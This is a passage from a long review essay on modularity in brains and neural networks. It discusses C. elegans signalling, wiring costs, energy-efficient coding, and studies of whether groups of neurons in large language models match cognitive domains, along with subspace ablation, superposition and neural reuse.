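Signals can also travel between neurons by indirect routes, so it would be unfair to compare the measured responses with direct connections alone. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network, using the wiring diagram to set connection strengths and gene activity to estimate which connections excite and which inhibit. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have larger measured responses, but the predictions had an overall R² below zero, meaning they fitted worse than predicting the average response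 for every pair. Fitting the strengths and signs to the measurements improved the agreement, but it remained poor.

Part of the explanation is that neurons also communicate outside synapses, by releasing chemicals that drift to other cells. The researchers tested mutant worms in which much of this release is defective. They found 53 pairs of neurons that responded in normal worms but not in the mutants, so these pairs might communicate only through such chemicals. In one pair, the neuron M3L activates the neuron URYVL, although no synapse joins them. The chemicals can also reverse the effect of a synapse. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY, but excites it because AFD also releases a peptide.

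Signals in the mutants agreed better with the wiring, but still not well, so these chemicals cannot be the whole explanation. Some of the disagreement may come from wrong assumptions in the simulation. The worms were also immobilised, and the genetic changes needed for the experiment made them less active than normal worms. Because the researchers counted only very reliable responses, 6 per cent is a lower limit. Chemicals that drift between cells may have less influence in larger brains, where distances are greater. Even so, the measured responses predicted which neurons would be active together in undisturbed worms better than either the number of synapses or the simulation did.

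### Wiring costs and changing goals

Long connections take up space, use energy and delay signals. A popular explanation for modules in brains is that evolution kept connections short by placing neurons that communicate a lot close together. According to the studies that Béna and Goodman review, brains come close to the shortest possible wiring, but they also keep some long-range connections, presumably because these speed up communication enough to make up for the space and energy they use.

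Artificial networks can develop modules for the same reason. Béna and Goodman mention two projects from 2023 that penalised long connections during learning, one by Achterberg and colleagues and one by Liu, Gan and Tegmark, called brain-inspired modular training. Both produced modular wiring but needed another technique besides the penalty. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) selected recurrent networks only for how well they predicted a chaotic signal. The networks settled into a narrow range of modularity and then lost costly connections within that range, although selection ignored cost.

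If connections carry no penalty, wiring modules may bring no benefit even when they match functional ones exactly. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) describes networks whose units were grouped by their inputs, such as bands of sound frequencies. The researchers restricted the recurrent connections to units in the same group, or let a tenth of them come from outside it. Neither arrangement was consistently better than random connections. If so, ordinary training would do little to favour such a match.

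A penalty on wiring pushes training toward fewer or shorter connections, but it doesn't directly limit what those connections carry. A single connection can transmit a finely graded signal at every time step, which may be enough to mix two functions. This would explain how the networks in Béna's thesis became more modular in their wiring but not in their functions.

Changing goals act on function more directly. Béna and Goodman cite work by Kashtan, Noor and Alon, among others, as showing that varying environments favour modular solutions. To see why they might, suppose a network has to report whether a picture contains both a circle and a square, and the task later changes to reporting whether it contains either. A network that detects the two shapes separately needs to change only its last step, whereas one without a separate detector for each shape may have to relearn most of the task.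 The separate detectors have this advantage each time the goal switches. This depends on the goals having parts in common, since neither detector would help with a new goal that shared nothing with the old one.

### When separate variables get separate neurons

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out exactly when it is efficient for each neuron to represent a single variable. In their basic model, the activity z of the neurons depends on a list of variables s, such as an animal's position and the location of a reward:

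z = Ws + b

The network must be able to recover the variables from its neurons' activity, which cannot be negative. Of the networks that meet these conditions, the best one uses the least energy, defined as the average squared activity plus a penalty on large weights.

A neuron that mixes two variables has the activity w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b. Its constant b has to be just large enough to keep the lowest value at zero. The alternative is to use two neurons, one for w₁s₁ with a constant b₁ and one for w₂s₂ with a constant b₂. If the variables have an average of zero and are uncorrelated, the only difference in the energy of the activity comes from the constants. Mixing is cheaper if

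b² < b₁² + b₂²

If both terms can reach their lowest values at the same time, then b = b₁ + b₂. Its square is always larger than b₁² + b₂², so separate neurons use less energy. If the terms never reach their lowest values together, a smaller b is enough, and mixing can save energy.

An invented example compares two ways for two neurons to represent two variables. In the separate code, each neuron represents one variable. In the mixed code, one neuron represents the sum of the variables and the other their difference, both divided by √2 so that the sum of the squared weights is the same in both codes.

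| Values of the two variables in the data | Correlation | Energy of separate code | Energy of mixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| each is −1 or 1, with all four combinations equally common | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| each is −1 or 1, and they are equal 80% of the time | 0.6 | 4 | 6 |
| one is −1 or 1 while the other is 0, all equally common | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The correlation in the second row doesn't change which code is more efficient, because all four extreme combinations still occur. In the third row the variables are uncorrelated, yet mixing them is more efficient because they never reach their extremes together. The more efficient code here depends on the range of combinations that can occur. Dorrell and colleagues call variables range independent when that range is unrestricted. Plotted against each other, such variables fill a rectangle out to its corners.

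For any number of variables, measured from their averages, the best code is fully separate if and only if every way of mixing them satisfies

(lowest value of Σ wⱼsⱼ)² + Σ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σ (wⱼ × lowest value of sⱼ)²

The middle sum runs over all pairs of different variables, and the angle brackets stand for an average over the data. The formula assumes that each variable's sign has been chosen so that its lowest value is no further from the average than its highest. Correlations therefore matter, but they may not be enough to change whether the best code uses separate neurons. Full range independence is sufficient for separate neurons, though not necessary. When the best code is separate, each neuron has a non-zero weight from only one variable, so the input wiring divides the same way as the function.

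The proof covers linear networks, but the same pattern appeared in nonlinear ones. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to report which region of an image contained a bright pixel and where in that region it was. Removing the corner combinations from the training data made the network mix the two variables much more than adding a correlation that kept the corners did. Without the biological constraints, the network did not separate the variables even when they were independent. This fits the earlier finding that units specialise less when their activity can be negative.

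The theory also helps explain two experiments that seemed to conflict. Both recorded grid cells, which fire when an animal is at any of several regularly spaced positions. In one, the cells' firing patterns shifted towards rewarded places, so they represented a mixture of position and reward, while in the other the cells still represented position alone. The first experiment kept the possible reward sites fixed all day, which ruled out many combinations of position and reward. The second alternated fixed rewards with randomly scattered ones, so every combination could occur, though some were much more common. Dorrell and colleagues trained networks on similar mixtures of rooms with fixed rewards and rooms with random ones. The networks kept position and reward in separate neurons unless every room had fixed rewards.

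This seems to conflict with the results from the two-module networks, which became less specialised as their digits became more correlated. An important difference is that the theory concerns single neurons under an energy constraint, not modules of 25 units. The measures differ too. If the digits often match, a probe that can identify one can also guess the other, so a module may look less specialised even if its function hasn't changed. Dorrell and colleagues avoid this by measuring what a neuron reveals about one variable when the others are already known.

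That correction works only if the experimenter knows all the relevant variables. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated but range-independent, and each neuron came to represent just one object. When they then analysed the neurons ignoring one object, the neurons that tracked it appeared to respond to a mixture of the other two.

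## Do the modules found in language models match cognitive skills?

An experimenter can list the variables a small network must represent to track three objects, but nobody has such a list for a large language model, which can correct grammar, do arithmetic and guess how a character in a story feels. Researchers therefore usually borrow a list of skills from psychology or neuroscience and check whether the model's parts divide the same way. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) found groups of neurons that closely matched four domains of human thought. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) found no match between a model's skill groups and the categories psychologists use.

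### Attribution patching

Han and colleagues collected 46 tasks in four domains. Imaging studies have linked each domain to a different network of regions in the human brain. The language tasks included making a verb agree with its subject, and the formal reasoning tasks covered arithmetic, logic and computer code. The physical reasoning tasks included predicting whether an object floats, and the social reasoning tasks included judging how a person feels.

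Each task consisted of minimal pairs, which are two nearly identical questions with different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" calls for "are", while "The key on the table" calls for "is". To find out whether a neuron matters for this choice, an experimenter can run the model on one version, overwrite the neuron's activity with its value from the other version, and see how far the answer shifts. But a model with two million neurons would need two million such runs for every question. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

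attribution = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is the change in the model's preference for the correct answer per unit of change in the neuron's activity. If a neuron has an activity of 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and a gradient of 0.4, its attribution is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. Restoring its activity for "keys" should therefore shift the model's preference by 0.6 towards "are". If the gradient were 0, the attribution would also be 0, however much the neuron's activity differed between the two words. The formula treats the effect as proportional to the change in activity, so it can be wrong for large changes.

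The six models had between 24 and 123 billion weights. The researchers scored the neurons in the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each word position separately, but did not score the attention heads. For each task, they kept the highest-scoring 0.1 per cent, which was 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They defined the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

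### Four domains and four groups of neurons

The overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks from the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks from different domains. If each task has a set of 2,000 neurons, these figures correspond to about 460 and 117 shared neurons. Two random sets of that size from a model with two million neurons would share about two, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance.

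The researchers then used an algorithm to sort the tasks into four clusters. They set the number of clusters in advance but gave the algorithm only the overlaps, not the tasks' domains. The adjusted Rand index between the clusters and the four domains was 0.78.

They also tested the neurons by ablation. For every pair of tasks, they overwrote the neurons that mattered most for one task while the model performed the other. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points when both tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

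| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on the domain's other tasks | Accuracy lost on other domains' tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

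Formal reasoning has the most tasks and supplies two thirds of the same-domain pairs, so it dominates the average of 25.9 points. If all four domains counted equally, the average would be 19.1. The ablation results for social reasoning were not statistically significant, so the evidence for a separate social module is weaker than for the others.

The size of the effects also depends on what replaces the neurons' activity. Han and colleagues replaced it with each neuron's activity on the alternative version of the question, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, one of the models, doing this to formal reasoning neurons lowered scores on other formal tasks by 32.9 points. Replacing the activity with its average lowered them by 8.0 points, and setting it to zero lowered them by 6.2. With all three methods, the damage was still greater within domains than across them.

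All four groups of neurons were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, although many language neurons were also in the early layers. Splitting the model by layer, one of its most obvious built-in divisions, would therefore not have separated the domains.

Han and colleagues point out that nothing in the training of these models penalises the number of active neurons. Specialisation therefore does not require a need to save energy, which can favour separate neurons in brains. They suggest, but did not test, that separate neurons keep different computations from interfering with each other, both while the model processes text and while it learns.

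### Shared wording and a weaker model

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words, so a model might group them by vocabulary rather than by the reasoning they need. To check this, Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by the similarity of their questions, using four measures of wording or meaning. Agreement with the four domains, measured by the adjusted Rand index, ranged from 0.04 for the numbers one of the models assigns to words before any processing to 0.39 for a program that represents the meaning of whole sentences. All four values were well below the 0.78 from neurons. Tasks in the same domain also had higher overlap after the researchers adjusted for each measure, although the effect was smallest when they adjusted for sentence meaning.

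Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million weights. GPT-2 answered both versions correctly for 77 per cent of the language pairs, but for only 3 to 9 per cent of the pairs in the other domains, where guessing would give 25 per cent. The overlap within domains was 2.67 times the overlap across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the larger models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57. They conclude that the modules appear only if a model can solve the tasks.

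GPT-2 scored below chance because it tended to prefer the same answer for both versions of a question. Attribution patching is used to find neurons that change the answer when the question changes, and there are few to find in a model whose answer stays the same. The GPT-2 result is good evidence that the questions alone do not produce the groups, but it doesn't show that the neurons in the larger models do the reasoning.

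Some of these neurons might instead help choose between possible answers. Han and colleagues measured attribution at the last position before the answer, and tasks in the same domain often have similar answers. Arithmetic answers are numbers, for example, and the answers to several social questions are emotions. The tests of wording compared only the questions. Arithmetic tasks also shared neurons with tasks on computer code, some of which have words as answers, so the type of answer is probably not the whole explanation. A stronger test would separate the domain from the type of answer by asking physical questions with numerical answers and arithmetic questions with yes-or-no answers.

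### Skills, datasets and blocks of weights

Bhandari and colleagues began with 53 skills in four categories: memory and attention, executive function (which includes planning and reasoning), language, and social cognition. They had the language model GPT-3.5 list the skills needed to answer questions from 174 multiple-choice datasets. They then studied three models with about 7 billion weights each: Llama 2, its chat version, and Vicuna.

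They divided each model into blocks of weights. Every layer has seven blocks, four in its attention heads and three in its feed-forward part. To find out which blocks a dataset depended on, they estimated how much removing each weight would affect the model's error on that dataset, and pruned the least important weights. The importance of a block was

importance = (1 − change in accuracy) × share of the block's weights kept

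For example, if pruning changed accuracy by 10 percentage points and left 80 per cent of a block's weights, the block's importance would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The researchers scored the link between each skill and each block by multiplying the number of questions in a dataset that needed the skill by the block's importance for that dataset, then adding up the results across datasets. Two skills were strongly linked if they depended heavily on the same blocks, and two blocks were strongly linked if they mattered for the same skills. Because this network of blocks is based on pruning importance rather than the model's wiring, the study does not test whether wiring matches function.

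Bhandari and colleagues grouped the skills with the Louvain method and compared the groups with the four categories. The adjusted Rand index stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08 across all three models, two pruning methods and every pruning level they tried, so the match was no better than chance. They found groups of blocks with significantly different mixtures of skills, but these mixtures did not follow the categories.

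In a second test, the researchers chose datasets that suited the skills of a group of blocks and trained only those blocks further. This changed the weights more than training random blocks did, but accuracy was not clearly higher. Training every block gave the highest accuracy. The researchers take this as evidence that knowledge is spread widely within the models.

The random blocks were a demanding comparison because each was the same type as the block it replaced and came from only one or two layers away, and neighbouring layers may do similar work. The test also shows where a model can improve at a skill, which is not necessarily where it already carries it out.

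### Circuits for grammar and reasoning

The results of two other studies fall between these. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared five formal language tasks with five functional ones. The formal tasks concerned the form of language, such as verb agreement and plural endings. The functional tasks used language for something else, such as keeping track of which box holds an apple or naming a country's capital.

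They looked for circuits in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. A circuit here is a small set of connections that is enough to perform a task. Each connection, or edge, runs between two components, which are mostly attention heads or the whole feed-forward part of a layer. The researchers estimated the importance of each edge with a more accurate relative of attribution patching. They then kept adding edges, starting with the most important, until the circuit recovered at least 85 per cent of the model's performance:

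faithfulness = (circuit's score − corrupted score) / (full model's score − corrupted score)

The corrupted score comes from running the whole model on the alternative version of the question. The circuit's score comes from running the model on the original version, but with the signals on every edge outside the circuit replaced by those from the alternative version. The score might be, for example, the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is". If this is 0.8 for the full model, −0.6 for the corrupted model and 0.6 for the circuit, then the circuit scores 1.2 above the corrupted model and the full model scores 1.4 above it, so the faithfulness is 1.2/1.4, or 86 per cent.

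The median overlap was 0.15 for pairs of formal circuits. It was 0.11 for pairs of functional circuits and for mixed pairs. Nearly all the overlaps were above chance, but grouping the tasks by overlap did not reproduce the formal–functional division. Differences in circuit size may have hidden some similarity, as with the weights for addition and multiplication that Csordás and colleagues compared. The circuit for verb agreement contained 0.71 per cent of the edges on average and the circuit for naming an object's colour 3.00 per cent, so their overlap could hardly exceed 0.24.

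The division between formal and functional tasks was clearer when Hanna and colleagues tested the circuit for one task on another. Circuits for formal tasks did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and circuits for functional tasks did better on other functional tasks. Circuits can therefore do similar work even if they share few edges.

### Modules without a list of skills

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, did not start with a list of skills. They recorded how strongly each neuron in three Qwen2.5 models responded to many different texts, then sorted the neurons and the texts into matching groups. Each pair of groups formed a module. Their algorithm moved neurons and texts between modules to raise

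average activity within modules × balance score

The balance score prevents the algorithm from producing one huge module and several tiny ones. It is the harmonic mean of the module sizes, where a module's size is its number of neurons multiplied by its number of texts. For example, splitting eight neurons and eight texts into two modules with four of each gives a balance score of 16. If one module has seven of each and the other has one of each, the score falls to about 2.

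A language model summarised the texts that activated each module most strongly. The summaries described topics such as programming, mathematics and writing. With 20 modules instead of 10, a general writing module split into creative, formal and professional writing. In the largest model, which had 7 billion weights, a simple classifier identified a text's category 75 per cent of the time using only the average activity of 10 modules. It reached 71 per cent with modules from an ordinary clustering method.

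The result supports a link between neurons and topics, but the separation between modules is partly built into the method. Every neuron was assigned to exactly one module, so the method could not have found a neuron shared by two modules. Yu and colleagues did this to simplify the problem, and they suggest looking afterwards for other modules that a neuron takes part in. Their main experiments also involved no ablation, so a module's neurons may respond to texts about programming without being needed to write programs.

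### Neurons or blocks

The choice of unit could explain much of the disagreement between Han and Bhandari. Han and colleagues found neurons for all four domains in the same layers, so a block of weights would usually serve several domains. Suppose a block serves 100 neurons for language and 100 for arithmetic. Pruning it for either domain might leave that domain's 100 neurons intact. The share of weights kept would be the same in both cases, so the block would look equally important for both domains. Bhandari and colleagues could therefore have missed neuron groups like those Han and colleagues found, even if their models had them.

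The circuits of Hanna and colleagues have a similar limitation, because they treat the whole feed-forward part of a layer as one component. But they also include attention heads, which Han and colleagues left out. If different domains share attention heads more than feed-forward neurons, leaving out the heads would make a model look more modular. Neurons may not be the finest useful unit either, because syntax and meaning could occupy different subspaces of the same neurons' activity.

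Researchers could test the effect of the unit fairly easily by taking the neuron scores from Han's models, adding them up by layer or block, and clustering the tasks again. If the adjusted Rand index fell from 0.78 to about zero, the choice of unit would be enough to explain a negative result like Bhandari's. If the index stayed high, such a result would need another explanation.

### What the scores measure

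The studies also measure importance differently. Attribution patching on a minimal pair finds neurons that carry the difference between the two questions. It leaves out many of the neurons that both questions need, such as those for reading the question and producing an answer in the right form. A neuron with the same activity on both versions scores zero, even if losing it would ruin both answers. Pruning for a whole dataset keeps any weights that help with its questions, including those needed to read English, which should make different skills look more alike.

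Minimal pairs do not guarantee a clear division, however, since Hanna and colleagues also used them and found little sign of one in the overlaps. Researchers could isolate the effect of the scoring method by scoring the same neurons twice, multiplying the gradient first by the difference in activity and then by the activity itself. If the domains separated only with the difference score, they would probably share neurons whose activity cancels out between the members of a minimal pair.

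Hanna and colleagues raise a different problem with earlier searches for a "language network" inside language models. One study selected the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences and lists of non-words, then set them to zero and found that the model performed worse. But some neurons have activities up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, so this method tends to select them. Disturbing such neurons can damage everything a model does, so the worse performance would not show that they were specialised for language. Han and colleagues partly avoid this problem by checking that ablating one domain's neurons mostly spares the others.

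### How many neurons to keep

The threshold has a large effect even within a single study. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis while keeping different shares of the neurons:

| Neurons kept for each task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

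Larger sets overlap more by chance, but two random sets, each containing 5 per cent of the neurons, would overlap by only about 2.6 per cent, so most of the 10.2 per cent overlap between domains is not due to chance. Ablation showed the same trend in Qwen2.5-32B. Overwriting 5 per cent of the neurons reduced accuracy by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them.

The most important neurons seem to be fairly specialised, while the less important ones seem to serve several domains. Han and colleagues did not test whether the top 0.1 per cent of neurons are enough to perform a task, so these sets may be only the most specialised part of each mechanism. Hanna and colleagues kept enough edges to recover most of a model's performance, and found that overlaps within the formal tasks were about 1.4 times as large as overlaps across the division. Bhandari's models kept three quarters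 of their weights after pruning, and two random sets of that size would overlap by 60 per cent by chance.

These percentages refer to neurons, edges and weights, so they are not directly comparable. A better experiment would keep just enough neurons to recover 85 per cent of the performance on each task. It could then measure how many of those neurons the domains share.

### Model ability

Han's models were larger and more capable than Bhandari's, and the GPT-2 result suggests that ability matters. But GPT-2 is almost 200 times smaller than the smallest of the six main models, so it differs from them in many ways besides ability. Hanna and colleagues' models were good at all ten tasks, yet the overlaps between their circuits did not reveal a clear division. A model may need to be able to solve the tasks to have modules of this kind, but that ability does not seem to be enough for every method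 to find them.

The Qwen2.5 family would allow a more gradual comparison. Yu and colleagues used versions with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, and Han and colleagues used versions with 32 and 72 billion. Researchers could apply one method to all five, using only questions that every version answers correctly. If the separation still increased with size, differences in the ability to answer those questions could not explain the increase. Comparing one model at different stages of training would then help to separate the effects of size and learning.

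### Who chose the categories

Han and colleagues took their domains from brain research and chose or wrote tasks to fit them. They acknowledge that many of the tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, so they often had to make a reasonable guess about which brain network a task belongs to. They found that the tasks fall into the expected groups inside the models, but the comparison with brains is less direct. Researchers also disagree about the brain networks themselves, and Hanna and colleagues note that some question whether the form and the use of language can be separated.

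Bhandari's skill list fits language models less well. It includes auditory processing speed and echoic memory (brief memory for sounds), which a model that only reads text can hardly use. Most questions also need several skills at once, so a common skill such as reasoning gets its links from many datasets, which may blur any specialisation.

The four categories that Bhandari and colleagues used could not alone explain their result. None of the categories covers physical reasoning, so Han's formal and physical tasks would probably both count as executive function. If a model had exactly Han's four modules, putting those two domains in one category would lower the adjusted Rand index from 1 to 0.64, still far above the values that Bhandari and colleagues found. The labelling of questions and the use of whole blocks are more likely causes.

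Researchers could check the labels by asking several people to assign skills to the same questions and keeping only the questions on which they agreed. Choosing between lists of categories is harder, because a model can be divided in more than one useful way. One practical test is to group a set of tasks by each list, find the neurons that matter for each group, and predict which new tasks the model will do worse on when those neurons are ablated. The list that gave the most accurate predictions would be the best guide to that model, even if it did not match any familiar list of human skills.

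## Can one function be spread over shared and interchangeable parts?

A list of neurons, blocks or brain regions works as a list of modules only if each part belongs mainly to one function. But in many neural systems, two functions can use the same neurons in different combinations, one region can take part in many activities, and several parts can each do the same job.

### Two functions in the same two neurons

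Suppose a network has to keep track of two numbers, a and b, and does so with two neurons:

neuron 1 = a − b

neuron 2 = a + b

Later parts of the network recover a by adding the two activities and halving the sum. They recover b by subtracting the first activity from the second and halving the difference. If a is 3 and b is 1, the activities are 2 and 4. A lesion to either neuron disrupts both functions. Silencing neuron 1 changes both answers to 2, and silencing neuron 2 changes a to 1 and b to −1.

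If an experimenter instead subtracts 3 from each neuron's activity, the activities become −1 and 1. The later parts then recover 0 for a and the correct value of 1 for b. A similar change removes b and spares a. On a graph with one neuron's activity along each axis, a and b lie in two perpendicular directions, at 45 degrees to the axes. The two functions have separate subspaces but share both neurons. A stroke removes neurons and cannot remove just one of these directions, so no patient with this code could show the double dissociation.

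### Searching for the right directions

Saha and colleagues look for such directions by changing coordinates:

z = Qh

Here h is the list of the neurons' activities, Q is a table of numbers that mixes them, and z describes the same activity in new coordinates. They divide z into a block for function A, a block for function B and a residual for everything else. To ablate A, they convert h to z at every time step, set A's block to zero, convert the result back and let the network continue running.

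They constrained Q to different degrees. The scores below are for tanh networks that had learned 11 tasks, and compare two tasks that share no computation: responding away from a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli.

| Kind of map | What it can do | Double-dissociation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | sort units by their selectivity | 0.00 |
| Permutation | reorder the units in any way | 0.08 |
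| Orthogonal | rotate the axes, keeping all angles | 0.37 |
| Invertible (linear) | also stretch and tilt the axes, within a limit | 0.47 |

Every permutation is orthogonal, and every orthogonal map is invertible. An invertible map can separate some signals that a rotation cannot. If neuron 1 carried a + b and neuron 2 carried only b, the directions for a and b would be 45 degrees apart, so no rotation could line them up with perpendicular axes. Subtracting neuron 2's activity from neuron 1's would still recover a.

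The score is the smaller of the two intended losses in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended losses, or zero if the result is negative. For example, another set of tanh networks had to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a context signal.

| Removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
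| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points and the unintended losses are 3.6 and 2.6, so the score is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Only invertible maps worked in these networks, and the scores for units and rotations stayed near zero. Removing the residual harmed both tasks about equally. Each subspace therefore holds what is specific to its task, but each task also needs something outside its own subspace.

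The softplus networks, which have selective units, scored 0.59 with no map, 0.73 with an orthogonal map and 0.70 with an invertible one. Every orthogonal map is also invertible, so the best invertible map can't score lower than the best orthogonal one. The search must have missed it, so a low score at any level may reflect a poor search rather than a lack of modules.

### What stops a flexible map from finding modules anywhere?

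A map for 256 units has 65,536 adjustable numbers, and the experimenter trains it to separate the same functions it then appears to reveal. It is reasonable to suspect that such a map could separate any set of functions.

Saha and colleagues tested in several ways whether the maps' flexibility alone produces a double dissociation, and evidently it does not. In the motion and colour networks, learned maps had an average score of 0.26, while random maps that stretched the activity just as much scored 0.0009 and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. The method also failed, as it should, when one task contained the whole of the other or the two shared their core computation. In those cases, the best score in the tanh networks was 0.002.

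Even with these controls, the score covers only the two tasks in each pair, so it doesn't show whether performance on the other nine tasks is preserved. The search might find quite different subspaces for task A when it compares A with B than when it compares A with C.

The tests on vision and language models are weaker because they relied mainly on retrieval. The researchers trained a map to separate images' content and artistic style into two subspaces, then found each image's nearest neighbours in each subspace. In the image model Swin-Base, neighbours in the style subspace were 16 times as likely to share the image's style as neighbours in the content subspace. With a permutation, the ratio was 1.1. Syntax and meaning separated similarly in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, though the paraphrases used to test meaning often shared words with the original sentence.

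Retrieval shows that someone can read two kinds of information separately, but the model may not use them separately. In the motion and colour networks, a single direction predicted the strength of the motion well (R² of 0.77), yet removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Some of the image maps also stretched certain directions about 10,000 times more than others, so they could depend on differences in activity too small to matter to the model. Saha and colleagues suggest removing the content subspace and checking whether the model can still judge textures but no longer recognises objects.

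### More signals than neurons

No map can give three signals an axis each if there are only two neurons. A network can still store all three by placing them in directions 120 degrees apart and reading how far the activity extends along each direction, with negative readings counted as zero. If only the first signal is on, at a strength of 1, the readings are 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are both on at that strength, their readings drop to 0.5 each. The code works well as long as the signals rarely occur together.

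This is called superposition, in which several features share too few dimensions for each to have its own. Removing the first signal's direction lowers the reading for the second from 1 to 0.75 when only the second is on, so the first cannot be removed without affecting the second. Superposition therefore makes the separation between functions a matter of degree. Spreading a function over many neurons does not have this effect by itself, because a rotation can spread two functions over every neuron in a network and leave their subspaces fully separate.

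### Neurons with more than one job

In the two-neuron example, the functions share cells but use different combinations of them. A more familiar claim is neural reuse, the idea that the brain uses the same part for different purposes. Anderson and Finlay (2014), in *Allocating structure to function*, argue that such reuse is normal in brains and that dedicated circuits are rare even in simple animals.

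Some of the evidence comes from the roundworm *C. elegans*. One of its smell neurons, AWC-ON, can direct the worm towards or away from the same odour, depending on which neuromodulators (chemicals that change how neurons respond) are present. The set of neurons behind a behaviour can also change. In well-fed worms, avoidance of the repellent octanol depends almost entirely on one type of neuron, ASH. After an hour without food, it depends on ASH and two other types.

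In crabs, a cluster of about 30 neurons produces two stomach rhythms, one for filtering food and one for chewing it. *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated* gives their periods as about 1 second for the filtering (pyloric) rhythm and 6 to 10 seconds for the chewing (gastric mill) rhythm, and describes two neurons that fire in time with both. Other neurons can switch between the rhythms. *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron* reports that the neuron LPG normally fires only with the pyloric rhythm, because it is electrically connected to that rhythm's pacemaker. When the researchers added a neuropeptide and silenced one other neuron, LPG alternated between short pyloric bursts and long gastric mill bursts.

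Firing in time with a rhythm does not show that a neuron helps to produce it. However, at least one switching neuron can coordinate the others in its second network, although they can also coordinate without it.

Most of the evidence in humans comes from brain scans. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* (de Wit and Matheson, 2022) describes an experiment in which volunteers watched videos while looking for either people or vehicles. Responses in almost every region of the cortex shifted towards whatever the volunteers were looking for. The paper also reports that reuse appears whether researchers divide the brain into 10 regions or 1,000. Finer maps may reduce reuse but don't remove it, so it can't be only a side effect of drawing regions too large.

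### One operation or many?

de Wit and Matheson distinguish two conclusions that one could draw from this. Under weak contextualism, a region takes part in different behaviours on different occasions. Under strong contextualism, which they defend, even the computation it performs and the boundaries of the relevant parts depend on the task. Nobody could then describe what a region computes without also naming the task.

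A region may contribute to many tasks by performing one abstract operation that they all need. An engineer would say that the adder in a microprocessor has the same function whether the player is playing *Donkey Kong* or *Space Invaders*. Similarly, the worm's AWC-ON neuron may detect the same odour every time, while other neurons determine whether the worm approaches. Many of the crab's neurons drive particular stomach muscles, and a muscle can be useful in both filtering and chewing.

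Whether a unit's operation stays the same can depend on what counts as an input. For example, a steady background signal can switch a unit between responding to either of two inputs and responding only to both. The unit's operation changes if only those two inputs are counted, but stays the same if the background is counted as a third. Both descriptions are correct, but the three-input description predicts the unit's behaviour in both contexts, while the two-input description does so only if the context is specified separately.

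A drawback of this reply is that it can lead to descriptions too general to explain much. Pan and Li (2022), in *Book review of the adaptable mind*, summarise the philosopher John Zerilli's view that the more partnerships a small brain circuit enters, the more abstract and generic its contribution becomes. "Integrates information", for example, would fit almost any region, whereas "adds two numbers" is specific enough to be wrong. A proposed operation is worth taking seriously if it predicts how the region will respond in a task that wasn't used to formulate it.

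Some operations may not belong to a single region. *Emergence in the brain, Part II* discusses monkeys that had to remember where to move their eyes. An exchange between a frontal and a parietal area kept activity going during the delay. The two areas were so closely linked that the experimenters proposed treating them as one functional unit. A sceptic could reply that researchers may one day break "persistent activity" into simpler steps and find each step in one region. The post expresses doubt that this will usually work. Neither side has an agreed list of such steps yet, so the sceptic's view is reasonable to pursue but not established.

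Scans can also make reuse look more common than it is. According to Pan and Li, neighbouring patches of cortex may contain copies of the same kind of circuit, one for language and another for, say, movement. A scan would then show the region active in both tasks even though no single circuit served both. The networks that learned addition twice, once for each pair of numbers, had such copies.

### The same rhythm from different settings

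Copies are a form of redundancy. *Variability of Neuronal Responses* contrasts redundancy with degeneracy, in which structurally different elements can perform the same function. The standard example is the genetic code, where several three-letter codons can specify the same amino acid.

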